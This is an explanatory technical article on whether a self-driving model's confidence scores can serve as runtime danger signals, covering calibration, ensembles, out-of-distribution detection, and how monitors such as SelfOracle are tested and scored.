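# Detecting dangerous driving situations from model confidence, and where confidence fails as a safety signal

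## Confidence, danger and what a runtime monitor does

A self-driving car depends on neural networks, programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. The *driving model* is the network, or chain of networks, that turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and speed commands. Driving models make errors, and a wrong path has the same format as a right one. Engineers therefore often add a *runtime monitor*, a second program that runs alongside the driving model and raises an alarm when something seems wrong.

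Runtime monitors often track *confidence*, meaning any score that engineers read as a sign of how far they can trust the driving model on the current input. Uncertainty is its opposite. If confidence reliably fell a few seconds before trouble, the car could brake or call for help in time. But confidence describes the model rather than the road, so it can stay high even in a *dangerous situation*, which is a state from which a collision or road departure follows within a set time unless the planned action changes.

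### From one camera frame to a planned path

Traditional designs split the driving task into stages. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) lists these as perception (finding the road, vehicles and people), situation interpretation (working out what the vehicles and people may do next), planning and control. An *end-to-end driving model* is one system trained to turn sensor data into a plan.

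*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, an end-to-end model built to drive in CARLA, a widely used simulator. For each frame, the model takes one colour camera image and one reading from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The first part of the network merges them into a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings from above. The system then adds the car's current speed and the next target point on its route. The planner starts from random numbers and refines them in two passes into eight points spaced 250 milliseconds apart, which form a path for the next two seconds.

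It generates 128 paths in parallel, each from different random numbers, and picks one to follow. The distance between two points half a second apart on that path gives the desired speed, and the direction to a point further along gives the steering angle. A conventional controller converts both into throttle, brake and steering. The whole cycle runs about 29 times a second on a desktop graphics card.

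### Where the monitor sits and what an alarm can do

A monitor can take its input from several points in this chain. According to *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, it can use the raw sensor data, the network's intermediate results, its final output, or some combination. In EnDfuser, the three sources would be the camera image, the merged grid and the 128 paths. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), adds a check against a separate sensor, such as a second camera.

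A good monitor may not need access to the driving model's inner layers. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared monitors on VAD, an end-to-end planner, counting a planned path with a large average error as a failure. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A monitor that read only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, while one that read the inner layers reached 0.868. However, a large path error does not necessarily lead to a crash.

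The alarm matters only because of the *fallback*, which is what the car does next. Yatbaz and his co-authors say the fallback depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, the car hands back control. At Level 4, where no such person is required, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. The car could also switch to simpler software. The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies Mercedes-Benz with a system in which an end-to-end model does the core driving and a classical safety stack runs in parallel as a guardrail.

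All of these fallbacks carry risk. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. Emergency braking may be the wrong move on a motorway. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that responds to an alarm by landing on a busy road.

Timing is the other constraint. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should set in advance for every condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. In a car, the deadline deserves the most attention. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in two seconds and needs about 55 metres to stop under hard braking. An alarm two seconds before the car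 would reach a stationary obstacle therefore leaves just enough road to stop, while an alarm one second before leaves about half the distance it needs. A monitor's usefulness thus depends partly on its *lead time*, the time between the alarm and the event it predicts.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest source of confidence is the model's own output probabilities. An object classifier produces a raw score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Raw scores of 5 for "car", 1 for "van" and 0 for "pedestrian" give 97.6% for "car". Ferreira and colleagues stress that softmax only normalises the scores, although the result looks like a probability, and that it often yields overconfident predictions.

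A second source is the *spread* among several answers to the same input. Engineers can train several networks (an ensemble) and measure how far they disagree, or run one network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Both methods multiply the computing needed per frame, which is an obstacle in a car. EnDfuser gets its spread with less computing, from the 128 candidate paths. Wintel and colleagues convert each path into a desired speed and use the variance of the 128 speeds as the uncertainty.

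A monitor can instead measure *distance from the training data*. It stores a summary of the inner-layer values that training examples produced, such as their average and spread, and measures how far the current frame's values are from that summary.

*Reconstruction error* requires a separate network, an autoencoder, trained to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. SelfOracle, the best-known monitor for driving models, works this way. The weakness of this method is that the autoencoder and the driving model may learn different features even from the same images, so a scene that one handles badly may be easy for the other.

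Low confidence can also have different causes. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from too little relevant training data, and more data could reduce it. A model trained only on summer roads, for example, has it when it first encounters snow. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the situation itself. More training data would not settle whether a driver waiting at a side road is about to pull out. Of EnDfuser's 100 least certain moments in one full run of a benchmark, 83 occurred during interactions with other road users, and Wintel and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as at least partly aleatoric. They also acknowledge that variance alone cannot distinguish the two kinds, so an alarm based on variance cannot show whether the situation is unfamiliar to the model or inherently hard to predict.

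A score can also overstate or understate how often the model is right. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector labels a thousand objects "pedestrian" with a score of 0.9, about 900 of them should be pedestrians. Calibration that holds on test data may not hold on the road. Sinha and colleagues note that it is hard to preserve when conditions differ from those in training, which is when a monitor is most needed.

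### Unusual, unsure, wrong, harmful

Research on monitors often slides between four questions:

1. Is the input unusual?
2. Is the model unsure?
3. Is its action wrong?
4. Will harm follow?

Each can have a different answer for the same frame.

An input is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the data on which engineers trained the model, but the term is less exact than it sounds. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem with a set of small photographs brightened in steps. An image classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% at the first step, 55.2% at the next and 37.9% at the last. There is no obvious step at which the pictures stop being "in distribution". A monitor that rejected every picture brightened by one step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, and a monitor that accepted every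 original would let through the 6.3% that the classifier got wrong. The paper proposes judging monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, whatever the input looks like. That seems right, but it only replaces the first question, whether the input is unusual, with the third, whether the model is wrong.

Some uncertainty makes no difference to the driving plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) separates uncertainty about what an object is from uncertainty about where it is and how much room it takes up. The planned path rarely depends on whether the vehicle ahead is a van or a small lorry, but it changes immediately if the vehicle's rear corner sticks out into the lane. A monitor that adds the two kinds of uncertainty together will raise alarms over harmless uncertainty about the object's type.

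Whether a wrong output causes harm depends on the rest of the car and on what is happening on the road. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp doesn't change how the car drives, but missing a pedestrian on a crossing can kill. Sinha and colleagues give the similar example of a drone, for which missing a distant bird is less dangerous than missing a nearby tree. Speed and distance also matter, so overlooking a car 200 metres ahead is an error but not yet a danger. A predicted steering angle is always off by some amount, so a threshold is needed to decide when it counts as wrong. Harm can also occur when the driving model makes no error, such as when another driver runs a red light.

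### Confident or unsure, safe or dangerous

Confidence scores relate to the second question, but passengers care about the fourth. Combining the two in a table gives four cells. The examples assume that the monitor raises an alarm whenever confidence falls below a threshold.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident (no alarm)** | The car follows another at a steady distance on a clear motorway in daylight. | A pedestrian steps out between parked vans, the detector registers nobody, and the planned path runs straight on. |
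| **Unsure (alarm)** | The traffic lights at an empty junction have no power, and the car stops to ask for confirmation. | The car starts to change lane as another driver heads for the same gap, and its candidate plans split between braking and accelerating. |

Confidence works as a danger signal when the model is usually confident in safe situations and unsure in dangerous ones. A *missed danger* occurs when the model is confident in a dangerous situation, and a *false alarm* when it is unsure in a safe one. The remaining questions are how often these errors happen, why they happen, and what their consequences are.

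A detector attaches a confidence score only to the objects it reports, so when it misses a pedestrian, there may be no score that could be low. *TRIM* (2026) notes this problem in its discussion of monitors for object detectors. Planners can also fail when confidence is high. In one case in *SUPER-AD* (2025), a planner veered towards undrivable ground that the model's own map rated drivable with high confidence.

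A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how false alarms can disrupt traffic. It darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. In effect, the request is an alarm and waiting is the fallback. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests piled up, answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, over 96% of which ended with the car driving on by itself. The company adds that many things besides dark signals can cause such a stop, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the number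 of these stops caused by caution that day. Waiting is harmless when one car does it, but it was a nuisance when hundreds did it at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment on images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

Results from EnDfuser allow a rough count of false alarms and missed dangers. Of the model's 100 least certain moments, 7 involved a collision and 9 more involved some other unsafe behaviour. Wintel and colleagues recorded neither in the other 84. Missed dangers are harder to count, because a search through uncertain moments cannot find them. But the model hit other vehicles about 1.1 times per kilometre on this benchmark, which has 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. If the inspected run was typical, it contained several dozen collisions, most of them outside the 100 least certain moments.

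A lower alarm threshold would catch more of those collisions but also stop the car more often. The researchers tried a rule that brakes whenever the variance passes a limit. With the better of the two settings they report, vehicle collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, while the rate at which the car ran out of time on its route rose from 0.16 to 0.20. The overall driving score fell from 62.6 to 61.9, well within the variation between runs.

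## Why confidence and danger can come apart

Braking based on EnDfuser's variance prevented few collisions, but that result comes from testing one model with one simple rule. In theory, a driving model's confidence should fall before many of its errors. The argument for this is reasonable, but each step relies on an assumption that sometimes fails.

### The argument for confidence

Training corrects a network only on scenes that resemble its examples, so errors should be more common on unfamiliar inputs. Consistent with this, accuracy on the brightened photographs fell with each step away from the originals. The assumption is that most of the errors worth catching occur on unfamiliar inputs and few on familiar ones.

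Unfamiliar inputs should also raise uncertainty. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues explain why this happens in an ensemble of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error with rewards. The agents converge on similar answers in situations that training covered well, but they will probably propose different actions in other situations because training hasn't made them agree there. This assumes that separately trained networks diverge where training data are lacking.

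If both steps hold, uncertainty rises when errors become likely. For this to make driving safer, uncertainty must also rise early enough for a fallback to work, and the danger must come from a model error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the intended use. If a car's network cannot tell with confidence whether something is immediately ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake.

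*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) provides evidence for this argument. It tested a monitor that stores the patterns of neuron activity a traffic-sign classifier produces in training, and raises an alarm when a new pattern appears. The monitor raised an alarm on 4.58% of inputs, and the classifier had misread 54.54% of those. A usable classifier misreads far fewer than half of all signs, so the alarms must have been concentrated on mistakes. The two percentages do not measure how many mistakes the monitor missed.

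### Errors on familiar inputs

Guérin and colleagues dispute the assumption that errors come mostly from unfamiliar inputs. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which it is right, D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the true one. An ideal monitor flags every input outside the scope and no others. An out-of-distribution detector instead flags inputs that fall outside the training data, and the brightened photographs showed that these two sets of inputs differ.

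To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar images and tested two network designs on every pairing, for 54 combinations. They then used the known labels to simulate a detector that perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects absent from training, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated, or contained small changes designed to cause errors.

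A miss rate of about 7% may be too optimistic, because it depends on how many of the images are unfamiliar. If one image in a hundred showed something entirely new, the classifier that got 6.3% of its original photographs wrong would make about 624 errors on the 9,900 familiar images in a set of 10,000, and 100 on the new ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would catch 100 of those 724 errors, or 14%. It would catch a larger share for a good driving model, which errs less often on ordinary scenes. But the rarer unfamiliar scenes are, the larger the share of errors that occur on familiar ones.

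Testing monitors on unfamiliar images can also favour the wrong monitor. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but the comparison on unfamiliar images did not show this. Networks can also make errors on the images they were trained on, and one misclassified 127 of its 50,000. A monitor that is given these images as examples of normal operation learns to accept mistakes. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, and barely changed the share of its alarms that were correct.

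*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) shares three of its four authors with that paper and also judges monitors by the errors they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about aircraft that use cameras to land, cites the argument and treats out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

This argument does not rule out using confidence to detect errors. Unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error, but a confidence score could still drop on familiar inputs that are difficult for the model.

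### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Whether a model's confidence drops in a dangerous situation depends on how the model was trained. Guo and colleagues found that an older image classifier with five layers was well calibrated. A newer one with 110 layers was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

They attribute this overconfidence to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising the probability of each answer, say from 0.95 to 0.99, so training keeps increasing its confidence. In one run, the error rate on test images also fell from 29% to 27% during this phase, so the network became more accurate as it became overconfident. The networks date from 2017, and the size of the effect varied with their depth and the training method.

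As a remedy, Guo and colleagues recommend *temperature scaling*, which divides the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax step. With T = 2, the earlier scores of 5 for "car", 1 for "van" and 0 for "pedestrian" give 82.1% for "car" instead of 97.6%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this changes whether a network is too certain on average, but not its accuracy. It does not identify individual errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for confident errors, so that poor calibration could not explain what the search found.

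Good calibration isn't enough for a monitor. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never drops, even when it is wrong.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that moving an input far enough in one direction almost always pushes a ReLU network's confidence close to one. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its raw scores change linearly within each region. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top score and the others almost always grows in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns this growing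 gap into a probability close to one.

Suppose the scores of two classes differ by 0.5d, where d is the input's distance from the training data. The network's confidence in the higher-scoring class is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5d)), which rises from 62% at a distance of 1 to 92% at 5 and 99.3% at 10. Temperature scaling with T = 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence.

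The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They also found a partial remedy in training networks to give low confidence on random noise, which made the networks less confident on some unrelated real images too.

The evidence from real photographs is less tidy but more relevant to a camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When the alarm threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed, monitors based on output scores also passed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

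Li and colleagues explain this by the features a classifier learns. A network trained to separate cars from trucks learns the features that distinguish the two, so it confidently labels a dog "truck" if the dog shares some truck features. The opposite error also occurred when familiar photographs of several objects produced high uncertainty because more than one label was correct.

Training a network to be unsure about strange images can make it less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Accuracy on these altered images fell by over 10% when Li and colleagues trained a network this way with a set of unrelated photographs. That is a poor tradeoff for a car, which has to keep driving when drizzle changes how familiar scenes look.

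### Five models that agree

An ensemble measures confidence by how closely several networks agree, rather than by one network's estimate of its own confidence, but the networks can all agree on a dangerous action. Suppose a car with five driving models approaches a stationary lorry, and the models propose target speeds of 13.8, 14.0, 14.0, 14.1 and 14.1 metres per second. The mean is 14.0, about 50 km/h, and the standard deviation is about 0.11, which indicates high confidence even though the correct speed is zero.

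A standard identity shows what the monitor misses:

average squared error = spread² + (mean − right value)²

Here that is 196.012 = 0.012 + 196. The monitor can compute the 0.012 from the five answers alone while the car is driving, but it would need to know the right speed to compute the 196.

Suppose an obstacle is in the middle of a wide road, with room to pass on both sides. On a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), the five models propose steering values of −0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.29, which is large on that scale, although both paths are safe. An alarm is therefore false if the car follows any one of the models, but correct if it follows their average of 0.06, which steers it almost straight into the obstacle.

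Eilers and colleagues propose a correction for such splits. Their method counts how many agents choose each action and uses how evenly the votes are divided as a measure of uncertainty. It then subtracts the uncertainty in the most similar familiar situation. If the agents divide just as evenly around ordinary obstacles, the result is zero and triggers no alarm. The researchers developed the method in a gridworld, a simplified environment of squares, where a similar familiar situation is far easier to find than on a street. The subtraction also cannot help with the lorry, because the five models already agree and it can only lower their uncertainty.

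Five models could agree on a wrong answer because they learned from the same data. If each erred independently in 10% of situations, all five would err together in only one in 100,000, but if they shared every error, they would do so in one in ten. If their wrong answers were also alike, the spread of their answers would stay small. Real ensembles fall somewhere between independent and fully shared errors. Engineers can vary the models' starting values and the order of the training examples, but if no recording contains a particular lorry, none of the models will have trained on it.

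Disagreement in an ensemble reflects uncertainty about which network settings fit the data, and Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited data from ordinary scenes, it would vanish even for inputs unlike anything in the data. They showed the effect in a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that explicitly modelled uncertainty about its own settings. As they added training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network. A larger fleet that records more ordinary driving could therefore reduce the number of warnings without making rare situations any safer.

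### Dangers that leave the model confident

Many driving models learn by imitating recorded human driving. If nearly every driver in the recordings passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h, the model does the same with high confidence, and more recordings would raise its confidence further. Its uncertainty is about what drivers do on such a street, not what they should do. *SUPER-AD* reports that end-to-end planners often drift towards lane boundaries even in areas of high confidence. It addresses this by explicitly training the planner on road structure and driving norms, in addition to using uncertainty.

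A pedestrian hidden behind a van doesn't appear in the camera image, so the model receives an ordinary picture of a clear road. At 14 metres per second, with a quarter of a second's delay and hard braking, the car needs about 17.5 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, an alarm at that moment is too late. The car should have slowed down earlier because the van blocked its view, and a program can work that out from the geometry of the scene without a confidence score.

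A driving system can plan badly even when its perception is adequate. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) compared the learned planner of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, with a textbook planner that searches for a path, and gave both the same perception results. In 31 of the 182 simulated runs where UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route, so UniAD's planner caused those 31 crashes. A monitor that tracked only perception confidence would have been monitoring the wrong component. The planner's own confidence may have dropped in those runs, but the comparison does not cover that.

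Caution did not always help either. In some runs, another car hit the slower textbook planner but missed UniAD's faster one, which had already passed. A planner can follow a sensible path with justified confidence and still be in another driver's way. To anticipate such a crash, a monitor has to predict the other car's movement, which it cannot do by inspecting the driving model.

### Confidence as safety evidence

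*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) extends these cases to robots, drones and other machines that AI models control. Barak Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, and his review contains no new experiments. He uses *silent failure* for a system that acts with apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world while all its software keeps running. He lists sensor drift, blocked views and conditions absent from training among the causes. He argues that confidence describes a model's internal computation and cannot serve as evidence that an action is safe.

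He illustrates this with a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. Its stopping distance is vτ + v²/(2a) + margin, where v is the speed, τ the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If a blocked view leaves only 0.8 metres it can rely on, it should not proceed, however confident its planner is, because the formula does not include confidence.

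The formula also fails if the robot calculates the clearance from an outdated map. This is why Or wants a separate layer that checks, before the machine moves, whether its information about the world is reliable and whether the action is physically safe.

His central formal claim is that a high probability for an action does not imply that the system should authorise it. The lorry example is enough to prove this, but the claim is compatible with confidence falling before most crashes. His definition of silent failure includes any action that the system authorises on insufficient evidence, even if the action turns out to be harmless. That definition suits an engineer who has to justify a decision in advance, but a count of silent failures would overstate the number of dangerous situations.

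Or also states what would weaken his case, such as benchmarks in which a model's confidence alone consistently reduced or prevented silent failures across different robots, vehicles, drones and environments. A confidence alarm could fall far short of that standard and still be worth installing in one type of car.

### Whether correlation is enough

A defender of confidence alarms can accept all these counterexamples and still argue that the alarms are useful, because confidence only has to correlate with danger. Smoke detectors miss some fires and go off when toast burns, but people are still right to install them.

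In principle, low confidence can serve as a warning if it correlates with danger, but the correlation has to be strong enough to justify the car's response. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving are dangerous, and the monitor raises an alarm in half of the dangerous stretches and 5% of the safe ones. It produces 5 useful alarms and about 500 false ones, so an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to about 1%. That tenfold increase might justify easing off the accelerator, but not an emergency stop.

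The basic way to check the reply's claim is to run the model in a *closed-loop test*, where its actions change what it sees next, and measure whether low confidence precedes collisions by enough time to act. Replaying recorded driving cannot fully settle the question, because the recorded car does not respond to the model's mistakes.

A correlation between low confidence and collisions would still need a control. Busy junctions make models unsure and also lead to collisions, so the two could correlate even if the score only showed that the car was at a junction. Researchers could adapt a control from *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026), which studied attribution rather than confidence in three end-to-end planners. Attribution measures how much each part of the camera images influences the planned path. The arrangement of objects in the scene predicted collisions barely better than chance,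 with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.64. Attribution statistics predicted collisions far better, so they didn't simply measure scene complexity. The most informative statistic differed between planners, which suggests that a score chosen for one model may not suit another.

Researchers could also check confidence against harm, much as calibration checks it against correctness. *CoSel* (2026) did this for a system that estimates the probability of a collision on a candidate path. On simulator maps not used to train its predictor, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed collision frequency of 0.24, so the system overestimated the risk. For a confidence monitor, researchers would group stretches of driving by score and count the collisions in each group. If collisions do not become more frequent as confidence falls, the score is not a danger signal for that model. Researchers should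 count collisions separately for unfamiliar scenes, hidden hazards and other drivers' errors. Otherwise, a strong result in snow could hide the monitor's failure to ever raise an alarm for a pedestrian behind a van.

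## How runtime danger detectors are tested and scored

To test whether low confidence precedes collisions, researchers must decide how to divide a continuous drive into segments they can count, where to set the alarm threshold and what to leave out. Different reasonable choices can give the same monitor very different scores.

### From a drive to a count

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, devised a procedure to test SelfOracle, the monitor that uses reconstruction error. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, later reused much of it. It has six steps:

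1. Choose a driving model and a set of scenarios. The model should drive reliably in normal conditions, and some scenarios must be hard enough to make it fail.
2. Label every *misbehaviour*, meaning a collision or a departure from the road. The simulator does this automatically by registering contact between the car and anything other than the road.
3. Cut each drive into short time windows.
4. Mark certain windows before each misbehaviour as dangerous and the others as normal.
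5. Set the alarm threshold using normal driving only.
6. Compare the alarms with the labels. An alarm in a dangerous window is a hit, and silence there is a missed danger. An alarm in a normal window is a false alarm.

Labelling misbehaviours avoids having to judge individual steering commands. The right steering angle for a bend varies with the car's speed, but it is easy to tell whether the car left the road.

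Deciding which windows count as dangerous takes more judgement. Suppose a simulated car leaves the road 40 seconds into a drive, and its monitor raises alarms at 12, 31, 38 and 41 seconds.

| Seconds that count as dangerous | Danger caught? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 37 to 40 | Yes, at 38 | 2 (at 12 and 31) |
| 33 to 36, leaving four seconds to react | No, the alarm at 38 is too late | 2 (at 12 and 31) |
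| 30 to 40 | Yes, at 31 | 1 (at 12) |

SelfOracle's evaluation uses a rule like the one in the middle row, with a dangerous window of about three seconds that ends more than four seconds before the misbehaviour. This rule counts an alarm as correct only if it leaves time for a fallback. Its drawback is that it counts the alarm at 31 seconds as false, even if the car was already heading towards the misbehaviour.

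No row includes the alarm at 41 seconds. After a crash, the camera may show grass or a wall, which could set off almost any monitor, and the simulator then has to put the car back on the road. Counting those frames as dangerous would give the monitor easy hits, while counting them as normal would add false alarms that have little to do with how well it works during driving. Grewal and colleagues therefore drop all frames where the car is off the road. Stocco and colleagues also ignore at least five seconds after each misbehaviour.

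A crash that closely follows another has no dangerous window and doesn't affect the score. The SelfOracle dataset contains 765 collisions and road departures, but the main results cover only 526 dangerous windows. Repeated crashes probably explain most of the difference, so the test gives less weight to places where the car fails repeatedly.

A false-alarm rate means little without the window length, which changes the rate even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose each frame has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, which triggers an alarm. At ten frames a second, 9.6% of one-second windows would contain an alarm, compared with 26% of three-second windows. The number of windows with an alarm would be similar, at 344 and 312 an hour. In practice, consecutive frames resemble each other, so the gap between the two percentages would be smaller.

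Earlier studies used windows of 15 frames, which last 1.5 seconds at ten frames a second but 0.5 seconds at 30. Grewal and colleagues had recordings with different frame rates, so they measured windows in seconds. This changed the scores of SelfOracle and another older monitor. They also scored each monitor at different times before the failure. On average, SelfOracle caught 94% of failures one second ahead, 79% two seconds ahead and 64% three seconds ahead.

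### Setting the threshold on normal driving

Designers don't know in advance every danger the monitor will need to catch, so they set its threshold using scores recorded in normal driving. They pick a value that only a small share of those scores, ε, should exceed.

SelfOracle sets its alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail, to the reconstruction errors. In one example from Stocco and colleagues, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. Under this curve, about 5% of errors are above 0.056 and 1% are above 0.065, so a designer who accepts false alarms 1% of the time would set the threshold at 0.065.

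The actual false-alarm rate can differ from the target. One version of SelfOracle, which the rest of this discussion uses, raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal-weather windows when the target was 5%, but in only 0.2% when it was 1%. Grewal and colleagues tried targets as low as one in 100,000. Rates that low are hard to check directly, so setting them relies heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. If no false alarm occurs in n independent windows, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 one-second windows, or 83 hours of driving, without a false alarm.

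The measured false-alarm rate also depends on the driving conditions in which researchers count false alarms. With the 5% target, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate rose to 11.9% on drives with added rain, snow, fog or darkness. Grewal and colleagues count false alarms only on sunny drives, so an alarm in rain that the car handles well does not count against the monitor.

The 11.9% false alarm rate also excludes any false alarm that directly follows another, because Stocco and colleagues assume that the first alarm starts the fallback. The results include 16,242 normal windows for a version of SelfOracle that never raised an alarm, but only 8,649 for the version with the 11.9% rate. If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeated alarms, this version raised alarms in 53% of normal windows. The 11.9% rate suits a car that pulls over at the first alarm, but the 53% rate is more relevant for a car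 that slows down until the alarm ends.

### Precision, recall and the areas under curves

SelfOracle's counts from the drives in added weather and darkness show how the basic measures work:

| Measure | Formula | Target ε = 5% | Target ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | hits / all dangerous windows | 405 / 526 = 77% | 294 / 526 = 56% |
| Precision | hits / all alarms | 405 / 1,432 = 28% | 294 / 913 = 32% |
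| False-alarm rate | false alarms / all normal windows | 1,027 / 8,649 = 11.9% | 619 / 11,827 = 5.2% |

*Recall* is the share of dangers that the monitor catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal windows that trigger an alarm. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which equals one minus precision and is 72% at the looser threshold.

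Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into a single score, Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R). A larger β gives recall more weight, so choosing β means judging how many false alarms a missed danger is worth. F1 is 0.41 at both thresholds, although the stricter one misses 111 more dangers. Grewal and colleagues use F3 because they consider a missed danger much worse than a false alarm. On F3, the looser threshold scores higher, at 0.66 against 0.52.

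Two other common measures summarise performance across all thresholds. *ROC-AUC* is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. It is the same measure as the AUROC that Advani used to compare monitors. *PR-AUC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5 however rare danger is, but a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of windows that are dangerous.

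SelfOracle had a ROC-AUC of 0.924 and an area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) of 0.320. The near-perfect ROC-AUC can be misleading because it doesn't reflect how heavily normal windows outnumber dangerous ones. Ferreira and colleagues consider PR-AUC the better measure when the two groups differ greatly in size.

A high ROC-AUC can also come from thresholds that produce too many false alarms for use in a car. Suppose monitor A catches half of all dangers with no false alarms and ranks the rest at random, for a ROC-AUC of 0.75. Monitor B catches no dangers until its false-alarm rate reaches 10%, at which point it catches them all, for a ROC-AUC of 0.90. Monitor A would be more useful in a car, because B catches nothing unless it raises a false alarm in one in ten normal windows.

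None of these measures includes lead time. Researchers can build a minimum lead time into the labels, as SelfOracle's evaluation does, or report recall separately for each distance from the failure.

### When danger is rare

About one in 17 of the windows behind SelfOracle's 28% precision was dangerous. Real roads are much safer than that, and precision depends on how common danger is. If π is the share of windows that are dangerous, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then:

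precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one window in 10,000 is dangerous, recall is 77% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. In 10,000 windows, the monitor would produce an average of 0.77 hits and about 500 false alarms, so about 0.15% of its alarms would be correct. With one-second windows, lower false-alarm rates would give these results:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Precision |
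|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 36 | 0.76% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 7.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 44% |

The table makes the lower false-alarm rates look better than they would be, because it keeps recall at 77%, while a stricter threshold would also miss more dangers. One dangerous second in 10,000, or one every 2.8 hours, is also a high rate. For a car with one dangerous second in 10 million, or one every 2,800 hours, precision would be only about 0.08% even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

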